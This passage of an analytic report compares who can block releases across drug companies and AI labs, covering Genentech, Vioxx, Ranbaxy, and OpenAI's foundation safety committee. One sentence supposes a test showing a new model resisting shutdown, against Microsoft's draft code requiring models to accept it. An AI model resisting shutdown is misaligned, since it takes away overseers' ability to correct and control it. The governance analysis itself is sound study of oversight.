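Roche, a Swiss drug company, gave much firmer guarantees to Genentech, a Californian company that helped found the biotechnology industry. In September 1990 Roche bought 60 percent of Genentech for about $2.1 billion. Genentech kept its own managers and laboratories, and its remaining shares stayed on the stock market. Roche took only two seats on the board. Roche thought Genentech's scientists would discover more, and be less likely to leave, if they were not managed from Basel.

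Roche also obtained an option to buy the remaining shares at a price agreed in advance. In 1995 the two companies agreed to extend the option. That July, Genentech's board forced out the chief executive, Kirk Raab, after learning that during the negotiations he had asked Roche to guarantee a $2 million personal loan. The directors evidently thought that he could not bargain with Roche while asking it for a favour. After DeepMind's sale, none of its directors was in a position to protect the lab from Google in this way.

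In June 1999 Roche used its option and briefly owned all of Genentech. Within weeks it sold about a sixth of the shares back to the public. Investors would pay more for those shares if Roche could not later buy them back cheaply, so Roche signed an affiliation agreement that limited its power.

To merge with Genentech, Roche had to win a majority of the outside shareholders' votes, and no single investor could cast more than 5 percent of the votes. If Roche lost, it could still go ahead by paying a fair price. Genentech's independent directors would choose two investment banks, each bank would estimate a range for the value of a share, and Roche would have to pay at least the average of the two midpoints. For example, if the banks estimated $90 to $110 and $100 to $120, Roche would have to pay at least $105 a share.

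The agreement therefore never gave the outside shareholders a veto. It let Roche take over the whole company if it paid enough.

In July 2008, Roche owned about 56 percent of Genentech and offered $89 a share for the rest. A committee of three independent directors rejected the offer as too low. In January 2009, after share prices had collapsed around the world, Roche cut its offer to $86.50 and took it directly to the shareholders. The committee refused again, and in March the two sides agreed on $95 a share, or $46.8 billion in total.

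| Date | Roche's offer per share | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | $89 | The independent directors rejected it |
| January 2009 | $86.50 | The independent directors advised shareholders to refuse |
| Early March 2009 | $93 | Talks continued |
| 12 March 2009 | $95 | The independent directors accepted |

Genentech's independent directors delayed Roche's buyout by about eight months and got shareholders roughly $3 billion more than Roche first offered, but they did not keep the company independent. That was not their job, because they represented shareholders, many of whom were happy to sell at the right price.

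By 2008 Roche had a strong reason to want full control of Genentech. Genentech had developed Avastin, Herceptin and Rituxan, cancer drugs that were among Roche's best sellers. Roche's right to sell Genentech's new drugs outside the United States was due to expire in 2015. Roche would then have had to negotiate a new agreement with a company that knew how much Roche needed its drugs.

After the buyout, Roche combined the two companies' late-stage trials, manufacturing and American sales. It kept Genentech's early research as a separate unit with its own head, and more than a decade later was still running it alongside Roche's own research organisation. Outside shareholders could no longer insist on this separation, but Roche seems to have kept it because it expected two independent groups to find more good drugs than one.

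The Genentech agreements protected the outside shareholders' money and, less directly, the scientists' freedom to choose their research. They did not give any scientist the right to hold back a drug that Roche wanted to sell. After 2009, Genentech's scientists kept the same limited freedom over early research, but Roche decided whether to take a drug through its final trials and on to the market.

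### Does an outside enforcer make the difference?

The evidence so far makes it plausible that a carve-out lasts when someone outside the parent company can enforce it, and fails when the technology becomes central to the parent's business. In December 2020, for example, the European Commission approved Google's purchase of Fitbit, which makes fitness-tracking watches, on condition that Google did not use European users' health data for advertising. The promise lasts ten years, and the Commission can extend it for up to ten more. An independent trustee checks that Google complies. This promise addresses much the same worry as Suleyman's promise about hospital data, but Google cannot end it by moving the Fitbit team to another division.

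| Safeguard | Was the text public? | Who outside the parent could enforce it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board and review agreement, 2014 | No | Nobody known | Google turned against the board after one known meeting |
| Ban on military uses, 2014, and weapons pledge, 2018 | Only the 2018 pledge | Nobody known | Google removed the pledge in 2025 |
| DeepMind Health's panel, 2016 | Yes | Nobody, though members could publish criticism | The company closed it after less than three years |
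| Hospitals' data contracts with DeepMind | Yes, with some redactions | The hospitals, with a regulator watching | They stayed in force, and moved to Google only with consent |
| Genentech's shareholder protections, 1999 | Yes | Shareholders and independent directors | They held until Roche paid to end them |
| Genentech's separate research unit, 2009 | Announced, but not as a binding contract | Nobody | Roche was still keeping it separate more than a decade later |
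| Fitbit health data, 2020 | Yes | The European Commission | Still in force |

The evidence supports the claim about outside enforcement fairly well. All three enforceable safeguards held, if we count Genentech's as holding because Roche followed the agreed rules when it ended them. Only one of the other four lasted.

The evidence supports the part about central technology less well. Google absorbed DeepMind Health even though it was a minor part of Google's business. Roche left Genentech's research alone because it was vital to the company. A parent company seems to end a carve-out that gets in the way of something the parent wants to do, and that can happen to a small unit as easily as to a large one.

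It is also hard to tell whether a safeguard lasted because it was enforced or because it cost the parent little. Google's promises about hospital and Fitbit data cost it little to keep because neither kind of data mattered much to its income. Genentech is the only case in which outsiders could enforce a safeguard on something central to the parent's business, and the parent bought them out.

Seven cases are too few to settle the question. Four of the seven safeguards lasted, including all three enforceable ones. If chance alone had determined which four lasted, all three enforceable ones would have been among them about 11 percent of the time (4 in 35). If we count Genentech's protections as having failed, because the company lost its independence, then three safeguards lasted, two of them enforceable. Chance would put at least two enforceable safeguards among those three about 37 percent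 of the time. Both figures also assume that the cases are independent, which is doubtful because five of them involve Google.

The sample is also biased, because reporters write about broken promises more often than kept ones. Founders may get enforceable terms mainly from parent companies that already intend to keep them, which would make the terms look more effective than they are. If DeepMind's founders did have a personal right to enforce the review agreement, DeepMind's row in the table is wrong.

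Lab founders who want a safety carve-out to last should also consider what its enforcer wants. The hospitals insisted on control of their patients' data because they were legally responsible for it. Genentech's shareholders wanted a good price, and they stopped resisting when they got one. An investor might also accept payment to give up the right to enforce a lab's safety terms. A better choice would be a regulator, or a charity whose trustees are not allowed to sell that right.

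## Who can stop a drug, and when has the power been used?

Drug companies answer to the kind of outside enforcer that DeepMind's founders lacked. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block a product, and the law also gives this power to some of a drug company's own employees. These powers have stopped many drugs, but they worked slowly or not at all in two famous cases, Merck's painkiller Vioxx and the generic medicines of the Indian company Ranbaxy.

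### From the first trial to the pharmacy

Before a company tests a drug on people, an ethics committee must approve the trial. Under American rules, hospital officials may turn down a trial that the committee has approved, but they may not go ahead with one it has rejected. The committee can therefore veto a trial, though the company can look for a more agreeable committee elsewhere. Some committees are businesses that charge companies for their reviews. In 2009 congressional investigators made up a fictional surgical gel and submitted a trial of it to three committees. Two committees rejected the trial and one approved it.

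During a trial, a data monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians compares the patients getting the drug with the others as results come in. The company's staff are not supposed to know which patients are in which group. As a biostatistician explained to WUWF (2006), the board can recommend continuing, changing or ending the trial. The company does not have to follow this advice, and it usually chooses and pays the board's members. American law requires a board for very few trials.

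A board has to avoid stopping a good drug because of chance results. If it tests the data on a harmless drug once, at the usual statistical threshold, it has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Testing five times as the data accumulate raises that chance to about 14 percent. Boards therefore often agree in advance on stricter thresholds, and on which outcomes, called endpoints, they will count.

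A company can hardly ignore the board when the endpoint is death. In December 2006 the board monitoring a trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, told Pfizer that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer ended the trial and abandoned the drug that day, although it had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib and its chief executive had praised the drug to investors two days earlier.

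A company's head of research can also end a project, but the chief executive can overrule that decision. A regulator's refusal is much harder to get around. In 1960 the company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. The law then allowed a drug onto the market after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, although Merrell contacted the agency about 50 times to press for approval. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Congress ended automatic approval the next year, so a drug now needs the FDA's explicit approval before it can be sold.

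After launch, the company's safety officer collects reports of side effects and passes serious ones to the regulator. The officer can warn managers but cannot take the drug off sale.

| Stage | Who can object | Who pays them | Can managers overrule them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and during a trial | Ethics committee | A hospital, a university or the company, through fees | No, but they can try another committee |
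| During a trial | Data monitoring board | Usually the company | Yes |
| Before applying for approval | Head of research | The company | Yes |
| Before sale | Regulator | Government, partly from industry fees | No |
| Before each batch leaves the factory | Quality unit or qualified person | The company | Not lawfully |
| After launch | Safety officer | The company | Yes, but they must still report serious side effects |

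### The employees who can reject a batch

American drug factories must have a quality control unit. The federal rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, gives the unit "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit's duties must be in writing, and the company must give it access to adequate laboratories. A manager who closed its laboratory to weaken the unit would therefore break the same rule.

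The rule sets no penalty for overruling the unit, but the general drug law does. A drug made in breach of the manufacturing rules counts as "adulterated" even if the pills have no detectable defect, and selling it is a crime. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Park* (1975), prosecutors can convict a manager who had the authority to prevent the offence, even if they cannot prove the manager knew about it. The unit therefore has a true veto over a batch, but its members are company employees, and the rule does not protect their jobs or bonuses.

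European law gives the same power to one person. *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires a manufacturer to employ or contract at least one "qualified person". Before a batch goes on sale, this person "must certify in a register or equivalent document" that the company made and checked it as the law and the drug's licence require. The register must remain available to inspectors for at least five years.

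The qualified person has more to lose than an ordinary employee. The directive's section on *Manufacture and Importation* requires governments to enforce the duty, either directly or through a professional code of conduct, and lets them suspend a qualified person as soon as proceedings begin. A false signature could end a career, so the qualified person has good reason to resist a manager who wants the batch shipped. The manager cannot lawfully sign instead. A large company might ask a second qualified person to review the batch, but that person would face the same risk.

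Little public data exists on how often these people say no. In 2015 the FDA proposed collecting each factory's "lot acceptance rate", which would show the share of batches it rejected, but the agency switched to a voluntary scheme after the industry objected. The FDA's yearly lists of inspection findings are more informative about weak quality units. Failure to write down or follow the unit's procedures is regularly among the most common faults. Many of these cases involve poor paperwork, but some are more serious. In one inspection report published by FDAnews, a company's procedures left out the unit's authority to reject batches, and someone outside the unit had released a batch of lidocaine cream.

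The quality unit and the qualified person check only whether a batch matches the approved product, so a correctly made batch of Vioxx would pass even though the drug itself was unsafe.

### The trial that found the heart attacks

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. Merck designed the drug to avoid the dangerous stomach bleeding that older painkillers such as naproxen can cause. In *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, Krumholz, Ross and colleagues (2007) report that some of Merck's scientists had worried from early on that the drug might make blood more likely to clot. These authors had seen Merck's internal documents while working for patients who were suing the company.

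Merck ran the two trials that mattered most to the fate of Vioxx. It designed VIGOR to show that the drug was easier on the stomach and APPROVe to find out whether it could prevent colon polyps, so neither trial was mainly about the heart.

| | VIGOR | APPROVe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,076 with rheumatoid arthritis | About 2,600 who had had colon polyps |
| Daily dose of Vioxx | 50 mg | 25 mg |
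| Comparison | Naproxen | Placebo |
| Length | Median of 9 months | Planned for 3 years |
| Result for the heart | 20 heart attacks on Vioxx, 4 on naproxen | 46 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting problem, against 26 on placebo |
| Monitoring board | Let the trial continue | Recommended stopping it |

In the VIGOR trial, patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as the comparison group, which was the result Merck wanted. But they also had five times as many heart attacks, even though Merck had excluded people who needed aspirin for their hearts.

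The extra risk was about six heart attacks a year for every 1,000 patients. A doctor with 50 patients on the high dose would have seen one extra heart attack about every three years, and would have had no reason to blame the drug. Only a trial or a very large set of medical records could reveal the danger.

Merck argued that naproxen had protected the patients who took it, as aspirin does. This was reasonable, but it fit the trial results poorly. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) cites trials in which aspirin cut heart attacks by about 30 percent. If naproxen worked equally well and Vioxx had no effect, there should have been about 6 heart attacks in the Vioxx group for the 4 in the naproxen group, but there were 20. Even the lowest plausible estimate of the ratio between the groups was 1.68, above the 1.43 that such protection would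 produce.

### What VIGOR's monitoring board did

During the trial, VIGOR's five-member monitoring board saw more heart problems in patients taking Vioxx than in those taking naproxen. At its last meeting, in December 1999, the board decided that the problems were not serious enough to stop the trial. Its members later told National Public Radio (NPR) that they could not tell whether Vioxx was causing harm, naproxen was protecting people, or both. Health Care Renewal's *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR* (2006) quotes NPR's investigation at length.

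The board asked Merck to analyse the heart problems as soon as possible, but Merck wanted to wait. The board's chairman, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted. Merck then offered to count only the problems reported at least one month before the trial ended, and Weinblatt agreed. The cutoff left out three of the 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group.

Those three were also missing when the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. The journal's editors later learned that at least two of the paper's authors had known about them four and a half months before publication (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005, *Expression of Concern*). The omission made Vioxx look somewhat safer, since the ratio would have been 5 instead of 4.25. The paper also described the result as a lower risk with naproxen, so a hurried reader could easily miss the higher risk with Vioxx.

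Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chairman of the safety board. Soon after agreeing to the cutoff, while some patients were still taking their pills, he signed a consulting contract with Merck worth up to $60,000 over two years. He told NPR that he had always used his independent judgement and that the board had finished its work by the time he signed. A Merck employee attended all of the board's meetings, including its private discussions, and wrote the minutes. Merck's lawyer denied that she had inhibited anyone.

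A more independent board might have made the same decision, because VIGOR had no placebo group and the evidence was ambiguous. But such a board would have had less reason to accept the cutoff.

At least one large Merck trial, which tested Vioxx for Alzheimer's disease, had no safety monitoring board, and nobody outside Merck had the job of comparing patients on the drug with those on placebo while the trial was running. The company reported 29 deaths among 1,067 patients on Vioxx and 17 among 1,075 on placebo, according to Medical Xpress (2008). Those figures left out deaths more than 14 days after a patient stopped taking the pills.

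### Research and marketing at Merck

Edward Scolnick, the president of Merck's research laboratories and one of the most powerful scientists in the industry, saw the VIGOR results in March 2000. He wrote to colleagues that the heart problems "are clearly there" and that they seemed to come from the way the drug worked. In January 2001 he raised the weakness in Merck's case with the chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, who was best placed to act on it. He told Gilmartin that nobody could prove naproxen's benefits explained the whole difference.

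A trial designed to measure the heart risk could have settled the matter. Merck considered one in 2000, but according to an internal document that Berman quotes, there was no "compelling marketing need" for it and it would send the wrong signal about the company's confidence. Merck also objected on scientific grounds, because a long trial against placebo would leave people in pain without treatment. By 2002 it had written a protocol for a study of heart outcomes, which appears in the contents of its *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*. It planned to combine the heart results of three large placebo trials, two of which were already under way. This approach avoided the ethical problem but was slow.

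*The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005), a memo from Henry Waxman to fellow Democrats in Congress based on 20,000 pages of Merck's documents, describes how the company used more than 3,000 sales representatives. They carried a "Cardiovascular Card" that made Vioxx look 8 to 11 times safer than other anti-inflammatory drugs and left out the VIGOR trial. In February 2001, the FDA's outside advisers voted that doctors should be told about VIGOR's heart results. Merck then ordered its representatives not to bring up the trial and to tell any doctor who asked that they could not discuss it.

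The separation between research and marketing kept the scientists' doubts out of sales meetings, but it did not stop marketing from running its own trial, ADVANTAGE. The trial compared Vioxx with naproxen, but its main purpose was to get doctors used to prescribing Vioxx, and Merck hid this from the doctors and patients who took part. Berman quotes an e-mail in which a Merck employee admitted that the trial might be a "seeding study" and suggested not calling it that.

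The FDA was slow as well. Merck gave it VIGOR's results in June 2000, but the drug's label did not mention the heart attacks until April 2002. Gilmartin attributed the delay to careful analysis on both sides. The FDA also had to negotiate with Merck, because it could not order a label change until Congress gave it that power in 2007.

### The withdrawal of Vioxx

APPROVe compared Vioxx with a placebo, so Merck could no longer attribute the difference in risk to naproxen. Karha and Topol write that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of clotting problems even though the trial excluded people with a history of heart disease. Nissen (2006) recounts in *ADAPT* that APPROVe's monitoring board recommended ending the trial. Gilmartin told the Senate Finance Committee at its 2005 hearing, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx*, that the board called Merck on 23 September 2004 and sent the data the next day. Merck withdrew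 Vioxx worldwide on 30 September.

The board could only give advice about the trial. Merck could have kept selling Vioxx while it negotiated a stronger warning with the FDA, but it withdrew the drug within a week of the evidence becoming clear. Vioxx had brought in $2.5 billion a year, and Merck's shares lost more than a quarter of their value in a day.

The evidence could have been clear much earlier. Joseph Ross, one of Krumholz's co-authors, had worked for the plaintiffs, but he and his colleagues analysed Merck's own trials. When they pooled them, they found that by June 2001 patients on Vioxx already had a 35 percent higher risk of heart problems or death, according to Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner*. By September 2004 the figure was 43 percent.

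David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, estimated at the same Senate hearing that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States. Gilmartin called such estimates speculation. They do extrapolate from two trials to millions of patients who took different doses for different lengths of time. But even a tenth of Graham's lower figure would be 8,800 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths.

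A regulator's safety scientists can face much the same conflict as a company's. In August 2004 Graham concluded from a study of medical records that nobody should use high-dose Vioxx. He testified that his managers pressed him to change this conclusion and threatened to stop him from presenting the work at a conference. The FDA office that had approved Vioxx was also responsible for regulating it after launch. To accept his conclusion, its staff would have had to admit that their earlier decision had gone badly wrong.

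### Did Merck's managers know?

Critics think Merck's leaders understood the danger and hid it. Berman points to a 1997 e-mail in which Alise Reicin, who later co-wrote the VIGOR paper, suggested excluding patients at high risk of heart disease so that a difference between the groups might not show. There was also an innocent reason to exclude them, because taking heart patients off aspirin for a trial could have killed some of them. Berman has stronger evidence from after VIGOR. In 2001 another Merck scientist, Briggs Morrison, called the company's analysis of the data "wishful thinking".

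Merck's board set up a committee of six outside directors to investigate, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Audit Claims Vioxx Execs Acted Responsibly* (2006). The committee hired John Martin, a former federal judge, whose team interviewed 115 people and spent more than 53,000 hours on the investigation, which cost $21 million. Martin found "no basis" for the claim that senior managers had knowingly put patients at risk to protect profits. He concluded that before APPROVe none of the senior scientists believed Vioxx caused clots. According to a passage quoted by Pharma Marketing Network, Scolnick, Gilmartin and the next head of research, Peter Kim, told Martin that they or their relatives had taken Vioxx until the day it was withdrawn.

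Martin criticised some of the marketing but attributed it to the sales team, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *'Merck Did Nothing Wrong,' Martin Report says* (2006). In the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, a securities lawyer said the conclusion was no surprise because lawyers are not paid to be impartial. William Bowen, who led the directors' committee, replied that Merck had no influence on the findings and that Martin had produced an unfavourable report for him in another case.

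People rarely give their families a drug they think is deadly, so Martin may well be right about what the senior scientists believed. But Scolnick's e-mails show that he knew the comforting explanation was unproven. Sincere belief also made the problem harder to catch. Merck's leaders could accept the explanation that suited them, and nobody inside the company had both the duty to test it and the power to hold back sales until it was tested.

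In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the patients' lawsuits over Vioxx. In 2011, it agreed to pay another $950 million and plead guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting the drug for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. Together, the two payments equalled a little over two years of the drug's peak sales.

### Ranbaxy's false data

Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company, invented some of its data, whereas Merck had argued about what real data meant. Ranbaxy made cheap copies of other companies' medicines. To sell them, it had to show regulators that each copy stayed stable in storage and reached the bloodstream as the original did.

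In 2004 inspectors from the World Health Organization found problems at a contractor that had tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs. Rajinder Kumar, Ranbaxy's new head of research, asked a manager named Dinesh Thakur to find out how far the problems went. According to *Bottle of Lies* (2019) by the journalist Katherine Eban, Thakur's team checked the company's records country by country and concluded that it had submitted false or unsupported data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries.

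Kumar presented the findings to a committee of the board late that year. According to Eban, the directors did not act on them, and management had copies of the presentation destroyed. Kumar soon resigned. Thakur left in April 2005, after the company accused him of misusing his work computer, which he denied.

Kumar had evidence as strong as a head of research could hope for, but he could still only advise. Ranbaxy exported to the United States, so its factories also had to follow the American rule on quality units, but the rule did little to help honest employees in a company where false records were routine. A quality unit can reject a bad batch only if its staff see the real results and are willing to act on them.

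In August 2005 Thakur began writing to the FDA under a false name. It still took the authorities years to stop the company.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2006 | The FDA sent Ranbaxy a warning letter after inspecting its Paonta Sahib factory |
| February 2007 | Federal agents searched its New Jersey offices |
| September 2008 | The FDA blocked imports of more than 30 drugs from two Indian factories |
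| February 2009 | The FDA stopped reviewing applications that relied on Paonta Sahib's data |
| January 2012 | Ranbaxy agreed to court-enforced controls on its data and factories |
| May 2013 | Its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company paid $500 million |

In November 2011, six years after Thakur's first message, the FDA approved Ranbaxy's copy of the cholesterol drug Lipitor. A year later the company recalled some of it because it might contain glass particles.

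The $500 million consisted of $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims. Thakur received about $48 million of it because American law lets people who expose fraud against the government share in what it recovers. No Ranbaxy executive went to prison. The settlement came eight and a half years after Kumar spoke to the board.

### What could carry over to AI

An AI company could copy the batch veto by naming one person who must sign before a model is released, forbidding anyone else to sign in their place, and guaranteeing that person enough compute for the tests. American drug companies must similarly give their quality units a laboratory. The signature would be a stronger safeguard if an outside professional body could suspend people who signed carelessly, and if releasing a model without a signature were illegal.

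Deciding what the signature would certify is harder. A qualified person compares each batch with a licence that specifies, often in exact numbers, what the drug must contain. But an AI company mostly writes its own safety standard, and each new model differs from the last. Certifying a model against a vague standard would protect the company more than the public.

An AI lab could adopt a monitoring board with fewer changes. Outsiders could see the results of dangerous-capability tests before the launch team did, and agree in advance which results would mean a delay. VIGOR suggests that the company's employees should stay out of the board's private discussions, and that board members should own no shares in the company and take no consulting work from it for several years. The board should also publish its advice, so that a company that ignored it would have to explain why.

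Drug testing relies much more on agreed endpoints than AI testing does. Doctors can count heart attacks among patients taking a drug and compare the total with a placebo group's. Testers can't wait to see whether an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, so they must rely on substitutes, such as how well it answers questions about making one.

Trials like those used for drugs would suit some other AI harms. A drug company would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that a drug doubled the rate of a side effect from one patient in 1,000 to two. Few drug trials are that large, but a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could reach that number in a day. It could give a new version to randomly chosen users who had agreed to take part, and compare their mental health with that of users who kept the old version.

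A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so it earns nothing from the drug during the review and has a strong reason to answer the reviewer's questions. AI companies need no such approval, so an internal reviewer who asks for more time has to justify the delay to managers who could otherwise start selling at once.

Their impatience is easier to understand when a product has a short life. A month's delay uses up about 0.7 percent of the remaining sales period for a drug with 12 years left before cheap copies arrive, compared with about 17 percent for an AI model that rivals will overtake in six months. A short life also leaves less time to find harms that appear slowly. The APPROVe trial ran for more than four years from its first patient until it was stopped early, and most AI companies would have replaced a model several times in that period.

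AI companies have one advantage over Merck. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, about two million people were taking it, and many still had pills at home. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone within minutes, though it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

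## How far today's AI labs can stop their own releases

Each AI lab decides who may approve a model's release and who may hold it back. No law requires an AI company to employ someone like a drug factory's qualified person, who must sign off on a batch before it goes on sale. The table compares six labs as of December 2026.

| Lab | Owner | Who pays for compute | Who decides on a release | Who else can stop it | Who can remove these people |
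|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Google | Launch Review forum (members not public) | Google's top managers, presumably | Google's managers; for DeepMind's head, Sundar Pichai |
| Meta's AI lab | Meta | Meta | Senior managers, under its 2025 framework | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg; nobody can outvote him |
| Microsoft AI | Microsoft | Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance, under its 2025 framework | The chief executive | The chief executive, whom the board can remove |
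| xAI | SpaceX | SpaceX | Elon Musk has the last word | SpaceX's board, in theory | Shareholders, but Musk has most of the votes |
| OpenAI | Its foundation (26 percent), Microsoft, other investors and staff | OpenAI, from sales and investors' money | The chief executive or someone he designates | The foundation's safety committee | The company's board for the chief executive; the foundation's board for the company's directors |
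| Anthropic | Founders, staff, Amazon, Google and the public | Anthropic, from sales and investors' money | The chief executive and a safety officer, under its 2024 policy; the prospectus is unclear | The board | The board for the chief executive; a trust and the founders for the board |

The first four labs belong to larger companies, and the parent's chief executive can overrule anyone there who refuses a release. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a body outside management some power over the people who run the company.

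### Labs inside a larger company

The head of DeepMind reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, who answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of shareholder votes. If they agreed, they could replace the directors, and the new directors could replace any executive who might overrule the Launch Review forum.

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders cannot remove him. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) promised to hold back any system that reached a "high" level of risk until the company had reduced the risk, and left the judgement to senior managers.

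A right to refuse also does little to stop unsafe products if reviewers approve things they should reject. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook that let chatbots have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta removed the passages allowing these conversations after Reuters asked about them.

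Meta has let outsiders overrule it on smaller questions. Its Oversight Board, which it funds through an irrevocable trust, makes binding rulings on whether a post stays on Facebook or Instagram, but has no similar power over AI models.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, but Musk already controlled both companies, so the sale did not put anyone new above him. A month earlier, people had used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children. xAI restricted Grok after regulators in several countries intervened. CNN reported that Musk had complained about limits on Grok's image generator before the scandal, and that several members of the small safety team had recently left. CNN did not establish that they left because of him.

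Microsoft AI, the division Mustafa Suleyman joined Microsoft to run in 2024, has no board, though he had once tried to give DeepMind its own. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on a model with dangerous abilities. Unlike the other three parent companies, Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its directors could realistically dismiss a chief executive who recklessly overruled those executives.

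In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

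The code does not appear to give any unit power over releases, because its rules apply to models, not managers. It could still help a reviewer if a test showed that a new model resisted being shut down. The reviewer could then point to a written rule that the model had broken, which is harder to dismiss than a general worry. But Microsoft wrote the code and can change it, so a manager who released the model anyway would answer only to other people at Microsoft.

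### The safety board Microsoft shared with OpenAI

Microsoft has also tried making release decisions jointly with OpenAI. It began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied the computing power for its models. The two companies later set up a Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before public release.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, in its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. He later acknowledged that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version, and that the safety board had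 not reviewed this beforehand.

OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, Keach Hagey writes that one director heard about it from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4. When Helen Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the joint board had approved only one.

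The India test was small and caused no known serious harm. But Microsoft had a copy of the model and owned the search engine, so it could launch the test without the joint board's approval. OpenAI could have made the board more effective by keeping each new model on machines that Microsoft's product teams could not use until the board approved the model. That would have been difficult while OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's computers.

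### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI now has a stronger safety body of its own. It started as a non-profit and later added a commercial arm to raise money. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the company.

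As long as OpenAI's foundation holds a special class of stock, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Without that stock, other shareholders could normally outvote the foundation, which owns 26 percent of the company. The foundation's power over directors is one of the promises in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that the state would not object to the restructuring. Delaware obtained similar promises.

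Under the agreement, when the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider what shareholders would gain or lose. The agreement also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee a right of approval over the company's safety-related actions. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it.

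Stokel-Walker explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene after that decision.

The company's managers cannot lawfully overrule the committee, so its power is closer to a true veto than anything else at the six labs. But the foundation's board set up the committee and could presumably weaken it by narrowing its powers or changing its members. The foundation must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but the agreement does not explicitly require the attorney general's consent.

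Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who could weaken the committee also oversee the business it is meant to restrain. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". To reduce this problem, a condition listed in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year.

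The chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only such director until September 2026, when the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about a month before the deadline. Both can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

DeepMind's ethics board had no known outside enforcer, but California can enforce OpenAI's promises in the state's courts. Neither side can end the agreement alone. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the company or to losing its exclusive right to appoint directors. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics who had opposed the original plan, called the result "a substantial improvement".

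### What the committee has done

The committee has delayed some releases. During the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Kolter testified that it had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up models on other occasions. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026) later quoted the testimony but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee acted.

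Kolter still chairs the committee, so he seems to have objected without losing his position. His testimony is good evidence that the committee can act independently on safety, though he was describing his own committee's record. Managers may also have accepted the delays because they were short. The committee has not publicly blocked a model that Altman was determined to release.

The committee has only four part-time members, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to give away its money. The foundation could probably fix this without Altman's permission. Under the agreement, the company must lend it staff and technology for free when it reasonably needs them, and the foundation's board has the final say in any disagreement.

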